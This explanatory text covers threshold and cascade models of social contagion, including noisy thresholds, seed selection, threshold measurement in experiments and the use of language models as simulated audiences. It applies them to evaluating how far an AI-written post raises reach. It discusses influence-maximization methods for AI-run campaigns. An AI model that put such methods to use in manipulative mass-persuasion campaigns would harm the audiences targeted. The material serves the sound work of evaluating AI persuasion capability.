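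The reason is again that the number of neighbours who must share is a whole number. A person with 11 neighbours needs three of them to share at a threshold of 0.20 but only two at 0.17. Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold*, treats all thresholds with the same K as a single condition. This is correct for people who need only one neighbour to share, but not for those who need more. A problem sheet for the University of Vermont's *Complex Networks, CSYS/MATH 303* (2010) includes an exercise on explaining the resulting extra jumps in the outline of the window, which occur at thresholds other than one-half, one-third, one-quarter and so on.

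Simulations show the same sensitivity to seed size. When Singh and colleagues raised the seed from 1% to 2% of the network, cascades still occurred at higher average degrees. For every threshold below 1, they found a critical seed share above which cascades become global. This share approaches the threshold as people gain more neighbours. For example, if everyone can see everyone and each person waits for 30% of the others to adopt, about 30% must start. They measured reach only among non-seeds. A test of an AI campaign should do the same so that it doesn't count the campaign's own accounts as people reached.

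Far outside Watts's window, the critical number of seeds can be large, but the switch to whole-network cascades is still sudden. In Whitney's networks of 4,500 people, with an average degree of 11.5 and a K of 4, about 215 seeds (nearly 5% of the network) set off a whole-network cascade roughly one time in five. Around that point, cascades went from never happening to always happening as the number of seeds rose by an amount typically equal to about 10% of the critical number.

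Near the critical number of seeds, some cascades almost died out and then grew rapidly, a pattern Whitney calls "near death". On the same network, with 220 seeds each time, one cascade died out and another spread across the whole network. A tester who stops a run when sharing nearly stops would record both as failures.

Most of these results come from random networks, which have fewer groups of mutual friends than real ones. Singh and colleagues compared a friendship network of 921 high-school students with versions in which they had swapped the links at random, leaving each student with the same number of friends. With 1% of students as seeds and a threshold of 0.18, cascades were larger and more likely in the real network. In some runs the cascade spread through one of the school's two communities before it reached the other. The difference between the real and randomized networks shrank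 when 2% of students were seeds.

A better message may also matter most near its source. *Cascading behavior of an extended Watts model on networks* (2021) gives the seeds' direct neighbours their own threshold. In some networks, lowering that threshold alone was enough to cause global cascades, as was adding seeds. A separate threshold suits a post that the seeds' neighbours read in the AI's words and everyone else sees only as a friend's summary. For such a post, lowering every threshold in the simulation would overstate the effect of the AI's wording.

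When thresholds vary widely, the sudden jump in reach can disappear. In *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015) modelled people with an average threshold of 0.5 and an average of ten neighbours. When thresholds varied little, reach jumped at a critical seed share. Once their standard deviation passed a point between 0.24 and 0.26, reach rose smoothly with the number of seeds. For thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formula gives a final reach of about 10% from a 1% seed and about 19% from a 2% seed. Doubling the number of seed accounts therefore multiplies reach by a little over 1.8, and each further account adds less than the one before.

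## What changes when people sometimes act against their threshold

In the models of Granovetter and Watts, a person who is one neighbour short of their threshold will wait forever. Macy and Evtushenko tested what happens to Granovetter's crowds without this assumption. Granovetter's rule is a step: the chance that a person acts is 0 while the percentage of the crowd already active, L, is below their threshold, T, and 1 once L reaches T. The replacement is a *noisy threshold*, under which the chance rises smoothly:

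p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here p is the chance that the person acts at a given step, and m sets how sharply it changes around the threshold. When the current level L equals the threshold T, p is one half. With m = 0.2, a person acts about 12% of the time when L is 10 points below T, and about 2% of the time when L is 20 points below. They fail to act at the same rates when L is 10 and 20 points above T. The larger m is, the closer the curve comes to Granovetter's step.

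Macy and Evtushenko used m = 0.2 and m = 0.1, with the lower value adding more noise. At 0.2, people depart from the step rule about 3% of the time on average, mostly when L is close to T. They also let people drop out after joining, because otherwise everyone would eventually join by chance.

### A gap that no longer holds

Under the step rule, Granovetter's second crowd, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, stops at one rioter. With m = 0.2, it rarely stops there. When only the instigator is active (1% of the crowd), each of the two people with a threshold of 2 joins with a probability of about 0.45. People with higher thresholds are less likely to join, but there are many of them, and on average about 4.22 people are active at the next step. The chance that nobody joins the instigator is about 1%.

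In the first crowd, which has someone with a threshold of 1, the average at the next step is 4.27 people. Under the step rule, the language model's wording multiplied reach by 100 because it lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1. When people sometimes act against their threshold, the same change adds about 0.05 of a person to the average, and the uplift is close to 1.

Macy and Evtushenko ran a similar comparison with the gap at a random place in an otherwise even row of thresholds. Under the step rule, the final size of the cascade depended entirely on where the gap was, and had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across groups. Noise reduced this variation modestly.

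The effect was much larger in groups drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point. Under the step rule, the standard deviation between these groups was 42 points. Although setting m = 0.2 made individuals less predictable, it made group outcomes easier to predict, because practically everyone in every group was active within 25 steps and the variation between groups almost vanished.

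When people always follow their thresholds, a crowd that stops at a gap in the thresholds stays there. If people sometimes act against their thresholds, the crowd gets another chance to cross the gap at every step. Once it has crossed, many people's thresholds are already met, so anyone who drops out by accident soon rejoins. Macy and Evtushenko tested whether this effect depended on using a smooth probability curve. They replaced the curve with a sharp step, giving people a 3% chance of joining below their threshold and a 97% chance once it was met. The effect was much the same, so the errors were carrying crowds across the gaps.

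Noise can also be understood as extra variety in thresholds, because at any one step a noisy person behaves like a strict person whose threshold has a random amount added to it. With m = 0.2, that amount has a standard deviation of about 9, so a large crowd drawn from Granovetter's bell curve behaves on average as if its thresholds had a standard deviation of about 15. That is well above 12.2, where his cascades jump.

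The jump still exists, but in a large crowd it now comes when the standard deviation of the thresholds themselves is a little over 8. A post that widened the spread from 12 to 12.5 had an uplift of about 25 under the step rule but has almost none here. Widening it from 7.5 to 8.5 would have no effect under the step rule, but could now trigger the jump.

### Cascades without an instigator

In a group where everyone has a threshold of 1, nobody ever acts under the step rule. With m = 0.2, each person has a 45% chance of acting when nobody else has, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. In a group of 100, about 45 people act at the first step and nearly all the others follow at the second. Across a wide range of threshold distributions, Macy and Evtushenko found a region where cascades reliably fail under the step rule for lack of instigators but sometimes succeed with noise.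 They found no case where noise stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

If some crowds would have spread the press officer's post by accident, the matched baseline in the denominator of U rises. It rises most in stalled crowds, where the AI had its strongest results under the step rule. Noise made little difference in groups of ten, but with it, groups of 1,000 drawn from the same bell curve reached full participation in about ten steps.

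However, the rule suits a riot better than a post. It lets people act when nobody else has, but Ana can't share a post that she has never seen. It also gives everyone a new chance to act at every step, so the result depends on how long the simulation runs. A person with a 2% chance per step has about a 45% chance of acting at least once in 30 steps. The length of time a step stands for on a real platform, such as a minute or a day, is a substantial assumption. Because people can drop out, the simulation counts those active at one moment, whereas a test of reach would normally count everyone who ever shared.

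### Long links around a ring

In a different kind of noise, people can act against their threshold only if at least one neighbour has acted, which avoids the first of these problems. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) used this noise to re-examine an influential claim from *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007). The claim was that when people need encouragement from several neighbours, behaviour spreads better through clustered networks, where a person's neighbours tend to know one another, than through networks with many links between distant people.

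A ring of 1,000 people shows why. Each person is linked to the two nearest people on each side and has a threshold of two. If two adjacent people share the blood bank's post, the next person in each direction is linked to both of them and shares it too. The post advances by one person in each direction at every step and gets round the ring in about 500 steps.

A rewired version of the ring keeps the links between immediate neighbours but replaces the links between people two places apart with links to random people anywhere on the ring. People still have four links on average. The next person along has only one neighbour who has shared the post, so under strict thresholds the post almost always stops with the first two people.

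Suppose instead that a person with only one sharing neighbour shares the post with a small probability, q, at each step. The stretch of people who have shared it then grows slowly along the ring. Once it is about 22 people long, there is on average one distant person with random links to two of its members. Those two links meet that person's threshold, so they share the post and start a second stretch elsewhere on the ring. Soon the post is spreading from many places at once.

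In the final version of their paper (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Eckles and colleagues prove that the post gets round a rewired ring of n people in at most roughly √n/q steps, ignoring a factor that grows very slowly. The original ring needs at least about n/4 steps, even with noise. In a very large network, the rewired ring is therefore faster as long as q is well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million people. In a 2019 working version, the crossover in simulations of 1,000 people came at a probability of about 0.0074, or one in 135. Those simulations applied noise to every link, so a single long link could sometimes carry the behaviour by itself.

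By the same reasoning, higher thresholds need more noise, on the order of 1 in 100 for a threshold of two and 1 in 10 for a threshold of four in a ring of 10,000 people. Adoption also has to last. Centola and Macy had already tried random thresholds and still found long links weak, but people in their simulations reconsidered from scratch at every step, so those who acted early usually stopped before anyone could join them. By contrast, a purchase is hard to reverse, and a shared post normally stays up.

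Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on the real social networks of villages in China, India and Uganda and of 40 American colleges on Facebook. People with two adopting neighbours always adopted, and people with one had a 5% chance of adopting at each step. In all five sets of networks, rewiring 10% of the links at random shortened the average time for the behaviour to reach 90% of people. Adding random links also sped up spread more than adding links between people who already had a neighbour in common. The results pointed in the same direction when the chance was only 0.1%. *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (2025) found that long links did not hinder spread in simulations with thresholds set as a number of people, although they helped less when thresholds were high.

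These results concern how fast the post spreads. On the rewired ring, strict thresholds determine whether the post reaches 1,000 people or two, but with noise it eventually reaches everyone. If a simulation runs long enough, even a much better post will therefore have an uplift of 1. A test with this kind of noise has to measure reach at a fixed deadline, and the choice of deadline will affect U.

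### Thresholds that nobody knows

Other threshold models use random numbers because the modeller doesn't know anyone's threshold. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked which people a company should give free samples to in order to get as many others as possible to adopt its product. In their main threshold model, each of Ana's neighbours has a weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1. She acts when the combined weight of her active neighbours reaches her threshold. The computer draws every threshold at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, then runs the cascade by the strict rule. Expected reach is the average over many such draws, which represent "our lack of knowledge" of the real thresholds.

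Averaging gives expected reach a useful property. Write σ(A) for the expected reach of a group of seeds A, and let B be a larger group that includes everyone in A. For any further person v,

σ(A ∪ {v}) − σ(A) ≥ σ(B ∪ {v}) − σ(B)

An extra seed adds at least as much reach to a small campaign as to a larger one that includes all the same seeds. Mathematicians call this form of diminishing returns submodularity.

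If Ana's threshold is known to be three, seeding one or two of her neighbours won't make her share the message, but seeding a third will. If her threshold is unknown and her ten neighbours each have a weight of 0.1, every seeded neighbour adds 10 percentage points to her chance of sharing.

To prove the result for a whole network, Kempe and colleagues describe a second process with the same distribution of outcomes. Each person picks at most one neighbour, with a probability equal to that neighbour's weight, and acts only if that neighbour does. Once everyone has picked, each seed reaches a fixed set of people, those whose chain of picks leads back to it. A new seed adds only the people the existing seeds don't reach, and the more seeds there are, the more the sets overlap.

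Diminishing returns make it practical to choose seeds well. Finding the best group of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a campaigner can add seeds one at a time, each time choosing the person who raises expected reach the most. This greedy method always gets at least about 63% of the best possible expected reach, apart from a small error from estimating reach by simulation. In a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, it achieved about 18% more reach than choosing the people with the most links. Many of the best-connected physicists were close together in the network, so seeding all of them added less reach than spreading the seeds out.

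The problem is far harder when thresholds are known and fixed. Kempe and colleagues (2015) show that even getting within any useful factor of the best result is NP-hard in general. Not knowing the thresholds makes the problem easier because the goal is then average reach over all the crowds that might exist, but seeds that do well on that average may still do badly in the actual crowd.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that all thresholds are equally likely. According to *Top-K Influential Nodes in Social Networks* (2018), returns diminish only if the threshold distribution is concave, meaning higher thresholds are never more common than lower ones. Granovetter's bell curve fails this condition because thresholds near 25 are much more common than thresholds near 0. In *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, Mossel and Roch proved more generally that expected reach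 has diminishing returns if each person's response to their neighbours does.

Macy and Evtushenko's noisy people don't respond that way. For someone with a threshold of 20 and m = 0.2, the first 10% of the crowd to act raises the chance of joining by about 10 percentage points, and the next 10% raises it by about 38. An AI campaign that doubles its accounts could therefore more than double its reach in a noisy crowd, as it could in a strict one.

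### One draw or many

A record of one cascade can't show whether people have fixed thresholds that the observer doesn't know or respond to their neighbours partly by chance. Kempe and colleagues prove that a model with random thresholds, drawn once, produces the same distribution of outcomes as a suitable model in which each newly active neighbour gets a single chance to persuade the person.

Suppose three of Ana's ten equally weighted neighbours have shared the post. If all thresholds are equally likely, there is a 30% chance that hers is low enough for her to share it. If it isn't, she won't share until at least one more neighbour does, however long she waits. If instead she had a fresh 30% chance at every step, as in Macy and Evtushenko's kind of model, her chance of sharing at the first step would be the same, but her chance of sharing within five steps would be 83%.

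Fixed but unknown thresholds and random behaviour call for different tests. When thresholds are fixed but unknown, one matched pair of runs shows the post's effect on only one possible crowd, so the tester repeats the pair with new thresholds. When behaviour is random, two runs with the same people and the same post can still differ, so the tester needs to repeat the run with the thresholds held fixed to measure how much the results vary. A survey of the town could reduce uncertainty about people's thresholds, but not the uncertainty that comes from random behaviour.

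If the AI chooses the seeds, it also matters whether the model draws thresholds before or after that choice. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (2017) draws them after, because whoever picks the seeds would not have full information about the people in the network. An AI that could see the thresholds first would be using knowledge that no real campaign has.

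### How much noise it takes

Some results of the strict models still hold when people sometimes act against their threshold. A small change in thresholds can still make reach jump, though at a different point, so inferring how persuasive a post is from how far it spread is still risky. Variation in thresholds also still matters, as does their average. Results that depend on a single missing person or a permanent stall no longer hold. The rule that clustered networks are best also fails, at least when adoption lasts. A smooth response curve also blurs the whole-number effects in Watts's model.

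For the largest uplifts, the amount of noise is decisive. In the town with an average degree of 6.5, the press officer's post has a branching number, B, of 0.73, which puts it outside the cascade window, while the AI's third version is inside. Suppose that anyone who should wait for two or more neighbours has a single chance, q, of sharing the post when the first neighbour does. In a simple random network with average degree z, the branching number becomes

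B + q(z − B)

For the press officer's post, this exceeds 1 once q is above about 5%. The table gives each post's average reach from one random seed in a town of 10,000.

| Chance of sharing after one neighbour (q) | Press officer's post | AI's third version | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7,800 | about 1,200 |
| 1% | 8 | 8,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10% | 5,600 | 9,000 | about 1.6 |

Noise of 1% barely changes the strict model's result, but at 10% the press officer's post has a 56% chance of a global cascade without the AI's help. The network, the seed and the effect of the wording on thresholds are the same in every row. A tester therefore can't interpret an uplift of 1,000 without observational data on how often people who usually wait for several friends act after just one.

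## Thresholds measured in people

Such data are hard to get because a threshold describes what a person would have done in situations that mostly never arose. Suppose Ana, whose threshold is three, looks at her phone when two neighbours have shared the blood bank's post and does nothing. When she next looks, five have shared it, and she shares it too. A researcher who knew exactly who shared the post and when might put her threshold at five. If the researcher also knew about her first look, they could conclude only that her threshold is three, four or five. If Ana had never shared the post, the researcher couldn't tell whether one more neighbour would have persuaded her or nothing would have.

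*The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) shows that even perfect timing data can't always reveal people's thresholds. For example, one of three mutual friends might have a threshold of 0, while the other two need one active friend each. After the first acts, a second follows. The third then has two active friends, and seems to have needed both. Reading thresholds from the number of active neighbours therefore makes people look harder to persuade than they are. In one simulation, everyone except the seeds had a threshold of 0.2, but this method produced a roughly even spread of thresholds and gave about 10% of people a threshold of 1.

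The team also followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, assuming that people checked their feeds whenever they tweeted. A user's threshold could be measured exactly only if one more neighbour had used the hashtag since the user's last check. Thresholds were uncertain for 21% of adoptions, not counting people who adopted before any neighbour had. For 19 of the 50 hashtags, this uncertainty was enough to change whether a second neighbour's use appeared to make a person more likely to adopt than the first did.

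One partial remedy is to study the people whose thresholds are known exactly and use their characteristics to predict everyone else's thresholds. This greatly reduced the error in simulations, but such people can be rare. When people had 20 neighbours on average, only about 13 of 983 adopters had an exactly known threshold.

### Paying customers on Skype

In *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) estimated people's thresholds from their first purchases of calling credit on Skype. The data covered 89 months from 2004 and a network of about 510 million registered users. They took each buyer's threshold to be the share of that person's contacts who had already bought credit. The average was 0.19, and the thresholds varied widely.

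Buyers with no paying contacts arrived at a nearly constant rate of about 19 per 100,000 users each month, and buyers with exactly one arrived at about the same rate. Adoption sped up because of buyers with two or more paying contacts, who connected many small, separately started clusters into one large one. In Watts's model, by contrast, a global cascade grows from a single seed through people who need only one active neighbour. A simulation of the blood bank's post with only one starting point would miss people who find the post by themselves, some of whom would share the press officer's version too.

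Fewer than 6% of active users bought credit during the period. To explain this slow spread, Karsai and colleagues added people who never adopt to a threshold model. When they varied the share of these people, the model's largest connected group of adopters came closest in size to the real one at 73%. Below 60%, the simulated service spread rapidly, and at around 90% it did not spread widely. The fitted model also matched the speed of adoption and the depth of the local chains, which the team had not used to choose the 73%.

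The 73% of users who refuse is an estimate, not an observation, and it depends on the model and on thresholds that the method tends to overstate. Karsai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who would have bought credit anyway can look like a follower if a few contacts happened to buy first. If the true thresholds are lower, the simulated service would spread faster, and matching the records would probably require even more people who never adopt.

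People who never adopt also limit uplift. Suppose reach counts sharers, and 73% of a town will never share any version of a post. No version can then reach more than 27% of the town, so if the press officer's version reaches 20%, U can't exceed 27/20, or 1.35.

The Skype records also provide evidence on whether thresholds are counts or fractions. In *Service adoption spreading in online social networks*, Iñiguez, Ruan and colleagues (2017) grouped buyers by how many contacts they had. The distribution of thresholds differed between groups when measured as numbers of paying contacts but was nearly the same when measured as fractions of all contacts. The researchers consider this strong support for fractions, as in Watts's model. But people who ignored their contacts could produce a similar pattern, because someone with twice as many contacts will tend to have twice as many paying ones.

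A better sign of influence is that, on average, 19% of a buyer's contacts had paid when fewer than 6% of all users had. Similar people tend to be friends, which could explain some of that difference, but Karsai and colleagues tested for this and concluded that influence was the larger cause.

### Paid choices about urns

An experimenter can avoid the problem with records by deciding how many adopting peers each person sees. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues did this in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, first posted in 2025 and since revised. They gave 399 online participants a choice between a safe box worth 100 points and a risky box containing 40 balls. Drawing a blue ball earned 300 points, an orange ball earned nothing, and a grey ball hid one of the two colours. Choosing the risky box represented adopting a product.

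The boxes varied in attractiveness and uncertainty. Among the visible balls, attractive products had nine blue for every orange, while unattractive ones had equal numbers of each. Both kinds came in three versions, with grey balls making up none, a quarter or half of the box. A seventh product had only grey balls.

For every product, participants said what they would do if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of their four peers took the risky box. The researchers later grouped each participant with four others, counted how many of those four had adopted, and paid the participant according to their answer for that number. Any of the five answers could determine the payment, so participants did best by answering honestly. The five answers show what the same person would do at every level of peer adoption, which a record of behaviour does not.

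In 92.9% of cases, a participant's answers about a product fitted a threshold, meaning that anyone who adopted at one number of peers also adopted at every higher number. Only 6 of the 32 possible patterns of answers fit a threshold, so random answers would fit about 19% of the time. This is good evidence that people can describe their choices with a threshold, but weaker evidence that they behave deterministically. Participants considered all five numbers of peers together, and Lazzaro and colleagues warn that this format may encourage tidy answers. Participants also answered only once for each product, so the experiment can't show whether a person's threshold would be the same the next day.

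The thresholds depended strongly on the product. With no grey balls, adopters' average threshold was 0.30 peers for the attractive product and 1.83 for the unattractive one. As uncertainty increased, the share of participants with a threshold of 0 or 1 fell from 82.7% to 35.8%.

Participants followed their peers both when the odds were hidden and when they could see every ball. Watching other people makes sense when the odds are hidden, although these peers had no extra information. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that when every ball was visible, the choice may have been close enough for any signal to change it, people may have been unsure how much they valued the gamble, or they may simply have conformed.

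Lasting differences between participants explained about 39% of the variation in thresholds that remained after the researchers accounted for the product and for traits such as age and caution. The other 61% came from the same people responding differently to different products. This supports Granovetter's view that a person's threshold depends on the situation.

An average threshold can miss part of a product's effect. More uncertainty raised thresholds among adopters, but it also slightly raised the odds that a participant would adopt once some number of peers had. A tester therefore needs to report both how many people would never share a message and the average threshold of those who would.

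Another 101 participants chose without any information about peers. For nearly all the products, they took the risky box more often than the main group did when it saw that no peers had taken it. Seeing that nobody has adopted seems to discourage people, so a post with a visible count of zero shares may do worse than the same post with no count.

The researchers then gave the measured thresholds to simulated people arranged in a ring, each with four neighbours. Two adjacent people adopted a product first, and everyone else considered it only after at least one neighbour had adopted it. The unattractive products barely spread, even after the researchers replaced local links with long ones.

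Watts's branching number, B, helps explain why low thresholds matter so much here. In a large random network where everyone has four neighbours, each new adopter can influence three more people, so B is three times the share of people with thresholds of 0 or 1. A share of 82.7% gives a B of about 2.5, and a share of 35.8% gives about 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for a global cascade.

### Choices between hypothetical products

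In *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) estimated people's thresholds from their choices instead of asking for them directly. They asked 300 people to choose between invented messaging apps and 296 people to choose between invented energy policies. Each option listed its features, such as video calls or cost, and the percentage of friends or peers who had already adopted it. Participants could also choose none. A statistical model then used each person's many choices to estimate how much they valued each feature and how much other people's adoption mattered to them. Researchers have since run the same kind of experiment on language models.

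A person's threshold is then

τ = R / γ

R is the person's resistance, or how much they prefer doing nothing to adopting a product that nobody they know has. γ is the value they would gain if everyone they know had adopted it. If R is negative, the person adopts regardless of what others do, and if R is larger than γ, they never adopt.

Suppose Ana's resistance (R) to sharing the blood bank's post is 0.6 and her γ is 2. Her threshold is R/γ, or 0.3, so she would share the post after three of her ten neighbours had. A better-written post that cuts her resistance to 0.4 lowers her threshold to 0.2. Her neighbour Ben also has ten neighbours and a resistance of 0.6, but he cares less about what others do, so his γ is 0.5. His R/γ is 1.2, which means he would never share the original post. The better post lowers it to 0.8, and he would share after eight neighbours had. The same cut in resistance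 lowers R/γ by 0.1 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. A tester who models better writing by lowering everyone's threshold by the same amount therefore assumes that everyone cares equally about their peers.

In the app experiment, other people's adoption could change the decision in 61% of person-app pairings, compared with only 20% of person-policy pairings in the policy experiment. Most participants supported or rejected a given policy whatever their peers thought. If a political post resembles those policies, better wording would help mostly by persuading readers directly, rather than through chains of people prompting one another.

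The statistical model also includes chance. When the only options are one product and nothing, it gives the same noisy threshold that Macy and Evtushenko used, with γ in place of m and shares of peers in place of percentages of the crowd. People who care more about their peers therefore have sharper thresholds. With Ana's values, the chance of sharing rises gradually, from 35% when no neighbour has shared to 50% when three of the ten have, which is her threshold of 0.3, and 80% when all ten have. In their simulations of spread, however, Tanase and colleagues made people follow the estimated thresholds strictly. This could greatly change the uplift for a post near the edge of the cascade window.

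The estimated thresholds were better than random ones at predicting choices that the researchers had held back, but that is a fairly low standard. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to install an app or live with a policy. Lazzaro and colleagues' participants faced real payments, but their decision was much less familiar.

Tanase and colleagues also simulated spread on real school friendship networks to compare ways of choosing seeds. They scored each method by the number of adopters it produced relative to its cost. Which method was best depended on what made a seed expensive, but the best one always used the estimated thresholds. If an AI campaign has this kind of survey data and the comparison campaign doesn't, part of the measured uplift comes from the survey data.

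### A message as a shift in thresholds

A test based on these methods could connect an AI's wording to reach. A tester would randomly assign people to read either the press officer's post or the model's, then ask whether they would share it after 0, 1, 2 or more neighbours had. The answers would give a threshold distribution for each post, and running both distributions through otherwise identical simulations would give U. The tester would measure how much the AI lowers thresholds instead of guessing, and the measurement would include readers whom the post put off.

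Lazzaro and colleagues did the second half of this calculation for their urns by running the thresholds for the attractive products and the all-grey product on real social networks. The table shows the average percentage of people who adopted.

| Grey balls | American school friendships | Chinese villages | Indian villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| A quarter | 87.3% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
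| Half | 72.9% | 69.2% | 81.0% |
| All | 5.4% | 16.6% | 15.7% |

Suppose two posts produced the same thresholds as the boxes in which a quarter and half of the balls were grey. The better post would have a U of about 1.2 in the school networks. If the posts instead matched the half-grey and all-grey boxes, U would be about 13.5 in the schools, 4.2 in the Chinese villages and 5.2 in the Indian villages. U therefore depends on the network as well as the message, even when the thresholds are measured.

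No one in these experiments read an AI-written message. The studies also didn't test whether wording changes thresholds, because the persuasion studies didn't measure thresholds and the urn study didn't vary wording. The urn task is a poor substitute for sharing a post, since participants chose privately, for money, and knew nothing about their peers except how many had adopted. People share posts publicly, and doing so can affect what their friends think of them. Survey results would be reliable only if people share what they say they would, which only records of real sharing can check.

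Showing people only four peers also makes low thresholds hard to measure precisely. Someone who adopts after one of four peers might need one neighbour out of 20 or five out of 20, and the results don't show which. For their larger networks, Lazzaro and colleagues assumed that the chance of adopting rises steadily between the measured points. Watts's model is most sensitive to these low thresholds when people have many neighbours, so a test of a post would need to show participants larger groups.

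In *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024) come closer to a real public issue by measuring thresholds for supporting affirmative action among more than 5,000 American adults, with money at stake. Under the design registered in *Eliciting thresholds for collective behavior* (2023), participants could make their choice of where to send a donation depend on others' choices. For 80% of them, choosing for themselves rather than accepting the default meant having their email address posted on a public website.

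People's thresholds shifted after federal support for affirmative action changed, but their beliefs and the benefits they saw in the policy stayed the same. A persuasion test that measures only beliefs could miss a change in people's readiness to act together. But this shift followed a change in government policy, and a single post may have a much smaller effect on thresholds, or none.

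## Language models used in place of an audience

Asking a new group of people for their thresholds every time someone drafts a post would be slow and expensive. It is cheaper to have a language model play each person. The tester describes Ana to the model, shows it the blood bank's post, tells it how many of her neighbours have shared the post, and asks whether she would share it too. The artificial people whose reactions a test records are its *simulated audience*. Granovetter and Watts gave their simulated audiences a written rule to follow, whereas the language model gets a short description of each person and the text of the post.

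The main attraction of using language models as an audience is that they can respond to a post's wording. In Watts's model, Ana is represented by a number, her threshold, and the tester has to decide beforehand how far better wording would lower it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave two small language models predictions of the next day's temperature in Boston and told them how many of ten peers had accepted each one. They then calculated the chance that the model would accept it too. As more peers accepted a prediction, this chance rose along an S-shaped curve, much like Macy and Evtushenko's noisy threshold. The curve shifted with the content, so less plausible temperatures needed more endorsements. One plausible prediction needed three endorsements from experts, or about nine from unreliable peers.

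A tester can also show a simulated Ana both versions of the post, restarting the simulation for each version and each number of sharing neighbours. A real reader who has seen the press officer's version can't then read the AI's as if for the first time. The simulation is useful only if the model reacts to other people roughly as Ana would, and Banerjee and Moghaddas did not compare their models with people.

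### The choice experiments repeated with models

*The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people by repeating Tanase and colleagues' two choice experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the participants. Each artificial participant received the age, gender, education and income of a real one, plus political orientation in the policy experiment. The energy policy experiment had 277 artificial participants and the messaging app experiment had 284. They chose between the same options as the real participants, and the researchers estimated their thresholds with the same statistical method.

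In the policy experiment, the percentage of friends who endorsed a policy had an average importance of 51.4% for GPT-3.5, 32.4% for Gemini and 12.8% for people. A feature's importance is how much a policy's appeal changes between that feature's best and worst values, as a share of the sum of these changes for all features. Friends' endorsement ranked first for GPT-3.5 and near the bottom for people. In the app experiment, it ranked first for both people and models. The models tended to have lower thresholds than people in both experiments.

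A high importance could mean that the models gave more weight to friends or less to everything else. Hitz and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed theories of social influence from research articles in their training data, or that they may give too little weight to the costs, uncertainty and damage to reputation that make people hesitate. The human participants also made hypothetical choices, but they had real energy bills to think about.

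The team then mixed people and models in 18 networks of school friendships. They ran 31,104 simulations, covering the spread of 36 policies and 36 apps for each model, with six different shares of artificial agents and two ways of choosing who started the spread. When GPT-3.5 played 20% of the population and a random 1% of people started the spread, support for the policies spread 1.14 times as far on average as in an all-human network, and the apps spread 2.22 times as far. Larger shares of artificial agents increased the spread further.

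The bigger increase for the apps is odd, since the gap in importance was so large for the policies. Tanase and colleagues found that other people's adoption could change the human participants' choice of app far more often than their choice of policy, which is a likely reason for the difference. Extra adopters among the models would therefore have led more of the people around them to adopt when the product was an app.

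These ratios compare two audiences for the same product, so they are not values of U, which compares two messages. They are most relevant to a platform where AI accounts behave like ordinary users. In a test that uses models in place of the whole audience, the difference between the two audiences is a source of error. Hitz and colleagues warn that predictions from current models "may systematically overestimate the actual size of the contagion".

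### An audience that follows too readily

Although U divides one reach by another, an error affecting both doesn't cancel out near a threshold. In Tanase and colleagues' formula, a person's threshold is their resistance to acting divided by γ, how much they care about what others do. Suppose everyone in a large random network has ten neighbours, follows their threshold strictly, and has a resistance of 0.6 to the press officer's post and 0.4 to the AI's. The table shows how many neighbours must share each post before a person does, and the uplift from a single seed.

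| γ | Neighbours needed, press officer's post | Neighbours needed, AI's post | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | about the size of the population |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An overly conformist audience makes each post's reach too large or leaves it unchanged, but it can make U too high or too low. If real people have a γ of 2 and the models playing them have a γ of 4, the test shows an enormous uplift where there is none. If people have a γ of 4 and the models have a γ of 6, the test misses an enormous uplift that is real.

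### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are several generations old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with current models. The nearest evidence comes from studies of related tasks.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, including Macy, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had sent people to separate copies of an online music market with the same 48 unfamiliar songs. Visitors to some copies could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In the 2026 study, 13 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the visitors in similar markets. Each visitor picked four titles from a list, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, one market hid the recommendation counts, eight showed them, and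 another eight also sorted the songs by popularity.

The counts moved the models' recommendations away from those in the market without counts. By the team's measure, this divergence averaged about nine times the human figure across models when visitors saw the counts, and about four times when the list was also sorted. More capable models followed the crowd less. With sorted lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. Weak models could therefore account for most of the excess conformity that Hitz and colleagues measured.

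Even so, the models were worse than people at recovering from a misleading start. In 15 of the 16 human markets with visible counts, later downloads matched the songs' underlying appeal better than earlier ones had. The models showed no such trend on average when the lists were sorted. A post that gets a few lucky shares early may therefore keep its lead in a simulated audience when a human audience would have lost interest. A tester needs more runs to tell whether a post spread because of its wording or by luck.

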